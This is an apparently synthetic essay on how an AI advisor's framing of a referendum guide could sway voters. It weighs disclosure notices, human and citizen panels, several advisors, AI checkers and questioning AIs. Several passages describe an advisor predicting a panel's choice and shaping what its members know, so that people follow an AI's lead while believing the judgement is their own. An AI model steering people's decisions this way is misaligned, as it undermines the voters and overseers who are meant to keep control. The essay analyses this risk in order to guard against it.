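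People may also follow a frame they know about because they cannot stop. Steffel and colleagues compare framing to a visual illusion, which still fools people who know about it. In their view, a default leads people to think first of reasons to keep it, and a warning does not tell them how to think differently. To test this, they had all participants read the disclosure and asked some to note briefly, before choosing, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item in the flat. Participants who wrote no notes took 4.4 more upgrades when upgrades were the default, compared with 2.4 more among those who wrote notes. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing, without asking them for reasons, did not help.

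If the participants had endorsed the default's influence, asking them for reasons should not have removed nearly half of it. The request mentioned both versions and favoured neither, so it is hard to see why it would lead people away from a default they had knowingly accepted. One could still object that the request was itself an influence, but the same objection applies to every attempt at debiasing.

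Another result from Loewenstein and colleagues is even harder to explain as endorsement. After completing the first form, participants received a second with nothing ticked. By then they all knew that other people had received the opposite defaults. Among those who had learned this only after the first form, 47 percent of answers still favoured comfort if that had been their default, compared with 36 percent if it had not. The first default could no longer save them any effort, and they had little reason to take it as advice. It may have changed how they thought about the question, or they may have wanted to be consistent, but neither would mean that they approved of its influence on their medical care.

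Bovens helps separate these cases by saying that when he acts on a nudge, he seems to follow a rule he cannot identify with. A voter can sensibly endorse the rule "follow the advisor's recommendation, because it knows more than I do", but she could hardly endorse the rule "approve the full change if the guide describes what people would gain, and refuse if it describes what they would lose". If she follows the wording because she takes it for a recommendation, the advisor can tell her that it did not mean it as one. If she then votes the same way, she may have her own reasons, or the wording may still be influencing her.

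She may also be content with either result, like Mary in Sunstein's health-plan example. Many of the hot chocolate drinkers probably were too. Their indifference made it harmless to accept a default about cream, but an indifferent voter who accepts a default about human nature also affects everyone else.

Not everybody needs disclosure. De Marco and Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even when it is hard to detect. A vegetarian can walk past sausages at eye level without knowing that anybody put them there to tempt her. Likewise, a voter firmly against the full change will refuse it however it is described. Disclosure matters most to voters without a firm view, but they also find it hardest to use, because they can learn from it which way the guide pushes them but not what they would choose without the push.

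### A notice for the referendum

Suppose the advisor chooses the favourable description because readers of it understand the risks better. A full disclosure might read as follows:

> The advisor wrote this guide, and every guide influences some votes. In tests, three features of this one mattered most. First, the guide describes the full change mainly by what people would gain, while an equally accurate version describes what they would lose. In tests, 14 more people in every hundred approved the full change after reading the version you have. The advisor chose it because its readers made fewer mistakes about the risks. It considered printing both versions together, but readers then tended to follow whichever came first. You can ask for the other version at any time. Second, the guide compares each option with life today. Comparing them instead with the life that present trends would lead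 to raised approval of the full change by 3 in every hundred in tests. The advisor chose life today because voters know it best. Third, if fewer than half of all adults vote, life stays as it is and another vote follows in ten years. The advisor proposed this rule because people can usually correct a mistaken refusal later, but not a mistaken approval. The advisor did not choose any of these features to raise or lower approval. Its test results are public. You can object to this guide until sixty days before the vote, and the organisers will publish every objection with a reply.

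The notice gives the 14-point difference but omits the totals of 62 and 48 percent, because telling people what most others choose can itself be a nudge. Gråd and colleagues used this method when they told some participants that about 80 percent of people donate in similar situations.

A notice like this lets people contest the guide. Opponents of the change learn that another version exists and can argue that it is fairer, and voters who dislike the guide can object while there is still time to revise it. The notice also makes the advisor accountable. If the advisor says that readers of its version made fewer mistakes, other people can repeat the test, and later generations can compare its stated reasons with its results.

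Disclosure therefore needs to come before the vote, because an explanation afterwards would give people a reason to object but no way to undo the result. Participants in the landlord experiment rated his conduct as more ethical when he explained the default before they chose (4.98 out of 7) than when he explained it afterwards (4.42), and they were more willing to deal with him again. But the early explanation improved their opinion of him without making them any less susceptible to his default. A candid notice could similarly lead voters to trust the guide more without reducing its influence on them.

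### Length, attention and overcorrection

The sample notice takes a minute or two to read and covers only three presentation choices. A guide of 400 sentences contains at least 400 choices of wording. Explaining each in a 50-word notice would take 20,000 words, or about 100 minutes of reading at 200 words a minute. Few voters would finish, and those who did might have forgotten the options. The wording of each notice would also need explaining.

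A sensible compromise is a short notice about the largest effects and a complete public register of the rest. Voters would then have token transparency for a few features and little more than type transparency for the others, unless they consulted the register. Journalists and critics could study the register on everybody's behalf, which would improve accountability a great deal. It would do less for consent, because what a critic learns about the guide does not help a voter who never hears of the critic's findings. The organisers, not the advisor, should set the rule for which effects go in the short notice, such as every tested effect above one point.

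Even a short notice may reach only some of the public. If half the voters understand it and the description then has no influence on them, the 14-point gap between the two versions falls only to 7 points. To narrow it further, the organisers could ask voters a few questions about the notice and explain it again to those who answer wrongly, but the right to vote should not depend on the answers.

Voters who do understand may also correct too much. Suppose that 62 percent approve after reading the favourable description alone, but only 54 percent when it comes with a notice, because many readers discount the good news. With the unfavourable description, the notice raises approval from 48 to 57 percent, because many assume that the change must be better than it sounds. An advisor that wanted approval and had to include a notice would now use the unfavourable description and openly admit that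 it discourages people, without telling them anything false. An advisor that can predict reactions this well can use the notice to influence the vote, so the rule against choosing a presentation for its effect has to cover the notice as well.

An advisor that can predict individuals could make the most revealing disclosure by telling a woman that she is about to approve the full change but would have refused it after reading the other version. She would learn from the general notice only that 14 people in a hundred choose according to the description they read, not whether she is one of them. After the personal disclosure, she could read the other version and reconsider. But she would still have seen the full change described first as a gain and then as a loss, with no unframed description to check the two against.

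## Having humans choose the presentation

Every description involves some framing, so voters may at least want other people to choose it. The advisor would supply facts and perhaps drafts, and a human panel would settle the order, the wording and the baseline. The panel would probably write a less clear guide than the advisor, but its members would have to live with the result, and the public could question or replace them.

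### The key to the candy cabinet

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that democratic control can answer the worry about being under someone else's will. One party has *alien control* over another if it can influence the other's life and the other does not control that power. In an example Schmidt takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back with 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with his choices without imposing her will on him, because he controls the arrangement. He need not exercise that control constantly, just as a rider who lets her horse wander is still in control if she would pull the reins when it went the wrong way.

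Schmidt thinks citizens can control a government's nudges in the same way, but only if a watchful person can detect each nudge and its purpose with reasonable effort, and the public can contest it through elections, courts, regulators and campaign groups. Critics say nudges are too subtle for this. Schmidt replies that car safety rules and European farm subsidies also shape what people can buy in ways few understand, yet democracies control those. He concedes in a footnote that framing may be harder to spot than other nudges and calls for more care where oversight is weak.

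On this view, the public could safely let the advisor draft the voting guide if a body answerable to the public could reject the draft. But Schmidt distinguishes control from consent. Someone who agrees to an arrangement and then loses all say over it has consented to it but doesn't control it, so control has to continue after a nudge is in place. In the referendum, the public can take back control only until the vote, so any challenge has to come before then.

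Control over the presentation must also be shared equally, but an elected panel might have a majority in favour of the full change. *Nudging within Political Liberalism* argues that the majority's will can justify some nudges, as a way of helping people act on intentions they already have. This reasoning suits a savings policy that most voters support, but a panel cannot use it to justify a wording before the referendum, because the referendum is supposed to reveal what the majority wants. Drawing the panel by lot, or giving each option's supporters equal seats, would avoid relying on an elected majority.

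Schmidt also argues in favor of public nudging because it can limit the power of private companies to nudge people without any democratic control. Similarly, if no public body writes an official guide, campaigners and companies will write unofficial ones, so even an imperfect panel may leave voters less exposed to other people's wills than no panel would.

### Arbitrating between generations

Guala and Mittone (2015), in *A Political Justification of Nudging*, give the example of Ann, who can spend her money on travel or save it for retirement. Young Ann spends it because only the fun seems vivid to her, and old Ann regrets this because by then only the pension does. Both preferences are stable, and they see no way to say which is the true one. Designers of pension schemes usually side with old Ann, but they could equally help her look back fondly on her travels. An earlier draft of the paper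 compares the designer to a third voter who joins one of Ann's selves to outvote the other.

They conclude that the best reason to nudge Ann towards saving is the cost to other people if she does not. Somebody will have to support her, and that person may not be born yet and so cannot vote. They give the example of their own country, Italy, where older generations have left younger ones with a large public debt. They call this justification political because it requires arbitrating among the interests of several parties.

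The referendum has even larger effects on people who cannot vote. If choosing its wording means arbitrating between the living and their descendants, and among voters who disagree, it seems to be a job for a political body rather than a technical expert, however capable. This supports having humans choose the wording, but it gives them little guidance. The next generation would clearly rather not inherit a debt, whereas what later generations will want from the full change depends partly on whether it happens. A panel of living people would also be arbitrating a dispute in which the living have a stake. Guala and Mittone themselves complain that Italy's ageing voters can steer politicians towards policies that harm the young.

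### How officials test a referendum question

Human institutions already choose the wording of important votes. In the United Kingdom, a law passed in 2000 gives this work partly to the Electoral Commission, an independent regulator that assesses proposed referendum questions. Its best-documented case is the 2014 vote on Scottish independence:

1. The Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?"
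2. The Commission hired a research company to test it. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes individual interviews with 203 people and ten group discussions with 62 more, all within a month in late 2012.
3. The Commission found the question easy to understand, unambiguous and not misleading. It nevertheless had substantial concerns about neutrality, as McHarg (2013), in *The referendum and the role of the Electoral Commission*, points out. Participants felt that "Do you agree" could lead voters towards yes, according to The Courier's *Electoral Commission rejects Scottish Government's independence referendum question*.
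4. The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" instead.
5. The Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted the new wording immediately, as University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* records.

A UK parliamentary committee had also objected to the original question, according to UK Parliament's *Committee welcomes Scottish Government's change of position on referendum question* (2013). The original question failed even though it was accurate and clear, so a rule that required only accuracy and clarity would have allowed it.

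The Commission changed more in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership. The government had proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should remain a member, with the answers "yes" and "no". The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and changing the answers to "remain" and "leave", so that neither side could campaign for "yes". In Scotland it had kept "yes" and "no", and the supporters of change had "yes". One answer still had to come first on the European ballot, and it was "remain".

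Nobody knows how many votes either change moved, because the testing was not designed to measure this. The Scottish study included 265 people. Even if Ipsos had given each wording to a random half of them and counted their votes, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about six points. Reliably detecting a two-point effect takes roughly 10,000 people per wording. Interviews can reveal what people misunderstand and what strikes them as unfair, but not an influence that nobody notices.

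Getting both campaigns to agree is probably the more useful safeguard. Each had a strong motive to check for a slant against its own side, and each could accept the question without knowing its exact effect on votes. Campaigns in the advisor's referendum could check a short ballot question in the same way, but they would find it harder to check a long guide to a way of life that nobody has tried.

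### Panels that write for other voters

Citizens' assemblies deal with longer material. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens, with a judge as chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. They heard from lawyers, doctors and ethicists, then from campaign groups on both sides, before discussing the evidence at small tables and voting in secret. Of those who voted, 64 percent recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, 66 percent of voters in a national referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the briefings had not moved the assembly far from public opinion, although the two votes were on different questions. An advisory group of experts helped choose the speakers, so it partly determined what the assembly heard.

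Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review comes closest to the proposal for the advisor. About two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days questioning the supporters and opponents of a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet for all voters. In 2010 most of the panel opposed a measure that lengthened some prison sentences. The measure passed, but in a survey experiment, people who read the panel's page were much less likely to support it than people who did not. Reading what the panel had learned may well have improved their judgement. The result also means that a few people can greatly influence a vote with a single page.

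Rotating the names on a ballot requires no such judgement, because officials follow a fixed rule and do not need to know how much being listed first helps a candidate. The organisers could set the order of the three options this way, but not the wording of the guide.

### The dilemma of the informed panel

Suppose a panel of fifteen people must choose between the two descriptions in the earlier example, which lead 62 and 48 percent of voters to approve the full change. If the panel knows these figures, it can decide the referendum through its choice, and a majority of eight can settle the future of humanity. Even a conscientious member who believes the change would be a disaster will find it hard to conclude that the favourable description is the clearer one.

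If the panel does not know the figures, its members cannot aim at a result, but the advisor may still foresee one. Suppose it gives the panel ten accurate drafts and knows that the change would pass under seven of them. If the panel picked at random, the change would have a 70 percent chance of passing. With a different list of ten, the chance might have been 30 percent. But the panel will look for the clearest draft, and an advisor that knows what people find clear can predict its choice. The panel would then take responsibility for a result that only the advisor had foreseen. A well-meaning advisor might not have compiled the list to produce that result, but it would be in the position of James, the cafeteria manager who knowingly left a layout as he found it.

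The dilemma disappears if the vote is not close. If every reasonable draft produces between 58 and 66 percent approval and a simple majority is enough, an informed panel can't change the result by choosing among them. The organisers could therefore test the drafts first, and worry about what the panel knows only if some drafts would pass and others would fail.

In a close vote, they could tell the panel how much approval differs between two drafts without revealing which one produces more. The panel could then reject a pair that differed by 14 points and ask for a closer one. But two drafts that produce 61 and 62 percent approval may both favour the change.

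The panel would do better to adopt a rule before anyone sees the results, such as using the draft whose readers make the fewest mistakes in a test of understanding. The panel can later learn how each draft affects votes without being able to use that knowledge to choose a draft. The difficulty is then in choosing the test questions, because if most of them are about diseases that the change would end, a draft that dwells on those diseases will win. Still, a fair set of questions is easier to agree on than a fair description, because each side can add the questions it thinks the other would like to avoid.

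All of this assumes that the panel can judge the drafts, but the panel learned most of what it knows about the full change from the advisor. The advisor will also have shaped the panel's sense of which facts are important. Like many of the analysts in the Anthropic experiment, the panel's members could follow an AI's lead and sincerely believe that the judgement was their own. Pettit's rider keeps control of the horse only if she can tell when it is going the wrong way, and she may never notice if everything she knows about the area came from the horse.

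### Who frames the panel's choice

The panel choosing the presentation sees its own options in some order and wording. Its choice also has a default, because something must happen if its members cannot agree. A second panel could set the order, wording and default for the first, but somebody would then have to set them for the second.

Whether this regress matters depends on how much influence survives each step. Suppose the advisor has as much influence over a panel that chooses between two descriptions as the Anthropic agents had over their analysts, who followed them 86 percent of the time. It can then raise the chance of either description to 86 percent or lower it to 14, a range of 72 points. Now suppose that an earlier panel chooses between two briefings for the later one, each as influential as the agents were, and the advisor can influence only the earlier panel. Its preferred description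 wins if both panels follow the lead they are given or if neither does, which has a probability of

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76.

The advisor's range has fallen from 72 points to 52, and a third panel would reduce it to 37. If the advisor could move a single panel by only 10 points, a second panel would cut its influence to one point. The regress is therefore nearly harmless if panels are hard to influence, but adding panels gives little protection if they are easy to influence. These figures are also optimistic, because the later panels would probably want to consult the advisor too.

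A human panel would improve accountability without reducing the advisor's influence, so human responsibility only partly answers the regress. Citizens reasonably hold ministers responsible for speeches that civil servants wrote, because a minister could have refused the speech and the public can remove her. A panel would likewise give the public somebody to question. But it could also make the advisor's influence harder to criticise, because the advisor could truthfully say that humans chose the wording, while the humans said that they had followed the best available advice.

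The organisers can at least check how much a panel depends on its briefing. They could appoint twenty panels of fifteen people, only 300 in all, brief them in different ways, and see whether they choose similar descriptions. If the choices varied with the briefings, the panels would be passing on the advisor's influence. If they did not, the public would have better reason to think the panels had made the choice themselves, though all twenty could still share an assumption common to every briefing.

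### Writing before asking, and letting opponents write

Humans could write the guide before they consult the advisor and let it correct only factual errors. This works well for matters that require no special knowledge of the full change, such as how to order the options, what happens if turnout is low and how large a majority approval needs. If people settle these rules before anyone makes a specific proposal, they won't know which side the rules will favour.

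Having people write the first draft helps much less with the description of the change itself. People who have not consulted the advisor know little about the change, so their draft would contain many mistakes and omissions. The advisor would have to decide which omissions were serious and how to word each correction, and after enough corrections it would have written most of the guide. The organisers could limit this by requiring each correction to be short, public and open to challenge. Even so, human drafting would mainly move the advisor's choice of wording and detail from the first draft to the corrections.

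Organisers could also let opponents of the change write half of the material. Both sides would then control the wording, instead of control passing from one party to another. Each could describe the outcome in its own terms and supply the baseline that the other left out. If one side calls the result an enhancement that everyone survives, the other can explain why it doubts that anyone does. But with three options, it is unclear what counts as half. If each option gets a third of the space, two-thirds will describe some kind of change. If the status quo gets half, supporters of the partial change will have only a quarter. One side must also come first, though the organisers can vary the order from copy to copy.

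Giving both sides equal space also doesn't ensure that their cases are written with equal skill. If the advisor writes for the supporters while humans write for the opponents, the opponents will be at a disadvantage, as the elite debaters were against AI. If the advisor helps both sides, both cases will reflect its choice of facts. It would be fairer to have humans write both cases and to give them equal, public access to the advisor's answers, so that each side could see what the other had asked.

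### Several advisors

With several independent advisors, voters would not depend on a single source to select the facts. If one advisor left out an important risk, another could mention it. How much this helps depends on how independent the advisors are. Suppose each of three advisors misses 10 percent of the important risks. If their omissions are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of the risks. But if half of each advisor's omissions come from something they have in common, such as similar training data, all three will miss at least 5 percent, fifty times as many. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data can also share weaknesses that outsiders learn to exploit.

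The advisors would need different aims as well as different information. Three systems that valued the full change in the same way could each choose evidence that favoured it. Voters would also hear the advisors in some order, and the first might set the baseline for judging the rest. Somebody also has to choose the advisors, and a public that cannot evaluate one superintelligent system may struggle to pick a balanced set of three.

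### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could inspect the guide for slanted wording before voters see it, rather than give them more advice. But research on AI agents suggests that it would be more susceptible to framing than a human panel.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked agents built on 17 models to choose between two products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. They varied, among other things, which product the agent saw first and whether a line of text called one a best seller. They also gave the same pairs of products to 30 people. Order changed the people's choices by 4 percentage points, and the added lines of text changed them by about 10. Some effects on the agents exceeded 90 points.

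More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), 3,600 agents bought groceries from a simulated shop that offered two products in each of six categories. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so that if promotion had no effect, the agents would choose the promoted product half of the time.

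| How the shop promoted the product | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | About 50% | About 50% |
| By selecting it in advance | 92% | 86% |
| By saying it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to keep a default and slightly more likely to follow other customers. Following other customers may be reasonable, since customer satisfaction is relevant to someone choosing tomatoes. But a default carries little information about quality, and most of its effect remained even when the agents reasoned.

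Small changes in the instructions matter too. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models decide how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a common fund. The models were more likely to give a number if it had been filled in beforehand. The effect was weaker when the instructions told them to select whatever number they preferred, and the same model could follow a default under one wording and almost ignore it under another. An organiser who asked an AI checker "Do you agree that this guide is neutral?" might therefore repeat the Scottish Government's mistake by leading the model towards a yes.

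People may not notice when a text influences the checker. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After ChatGPT's release, the listings became much more informative about which products an AI would select, but a study with human readers found little or no change in how informative they were for people. A guide could similarly contain features that lead a checker to approve it but that no human reader would question.

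These experiments mostly involved shopping and small games, which are different tasks from checking a guide, and the models are older than the best current ones. An AI that is susceptible to frames could still help by finding every sentence that has an equally accurate alternative, so that the organisers could test the alternatives on people. It should not have the final say on which alternative is neutral, because that would only move the choice of wording to whoever writes its instructions.

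### An advisor that asks questions

Koralus models his questioning AI on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions about a subject without trying to convert her to a particular view. The aim is what he calls *erotetic equilibrium*, in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever further questions she considered from an appropriate range. He gives the example of ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after thinking about his health and the delivery time. A large sign showing the most popular dishes might lead him to order something else, but he would change his mind on reflection.

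This resembles frame-invariant consent, with questions in place of descriptions. If a voter still approved of the full change after every serious question about it, she would have a strong claim to have made up her own mind. The order of the questions would matter less, because her answer would be the same after all of them. The proposal also removes the recommendation and leaves more of the reasoning to the voter.

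An advisor that asks questions still chooses what to make a voter think about. It could ask whether she wants her grandchildren to die of diseases that her generation could have ended, or whether she wants grandchildren who can still understand her. Both questions are fair, but a voter who heard only the first might vote differently from one who heard only the second. Koralus recognises that questions can be manipulative and accepts that the tutor's own view will guide which ones come up. He also notes that a novice often cannot tell what the tutor thinks. This restraint is a virtue in a tutorial, but in the referendum it could make the advisor's influence harder to detect than an open recommendation.

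The advisor also cannot ask everything, so someone has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus admits that no inquiry can settle this completely, because its own limits would be open to question too. He would leave the decision to communities of truth-seekers, whose shared sense of which questions are important changes as they learn. This suggests that supporters and opponents could agree on a public list of questions, and the advisor could put all of them to every voter willing to answer. The public would then share control of the questions, although the advisor would still control its follow-up questions, which depend on what each voter says.

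Koralus also wants people to own their AI systems and be able to choose among competing ones. A single advisor for all of humanity is close to the centralised arrangement he is trying to avoid. Giving each voter a personal AI would help only if those systems could learn about the full change from a source other than the advisor.

### Letting a group write its own statement

AI can also help people write a text together. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the most promising ones. The members ranked and criticised these, and the system revised the winner. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain,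 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

A group of supporters and opponents could use a similar method to write the description of the full change. They would share in choosing the wording, since the text would start from their own words and they could reject it. But the advisor would decide which drafts they saw by predicting how they would respond to each one. This would bring back the problem of the ten drafts, and the advisor would now also have every member's opinion in writing.

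The rule for choosing the winner also matters. Suppose supporters of the change give one draft 9 out of 10 for fairness and opponents give it 4, while both sides give another draft 6. A rule that picks the highest average, counting the two sides equally, would choose the first draft by 6.5 to 6. A rule that compares only the lower of each draft's two scores would choose the second by 6 to 4. The second rule seems better for a ballot text, because a side that considers the description unfair will find it harder to accept the result. It also gives each side something like the veto that the Scottish campaigns had in practice. A side that expected to lose could abuse this by giving every draft a low score, so the organisers would need a fallback text, and both sides would bargain with that text in mind.
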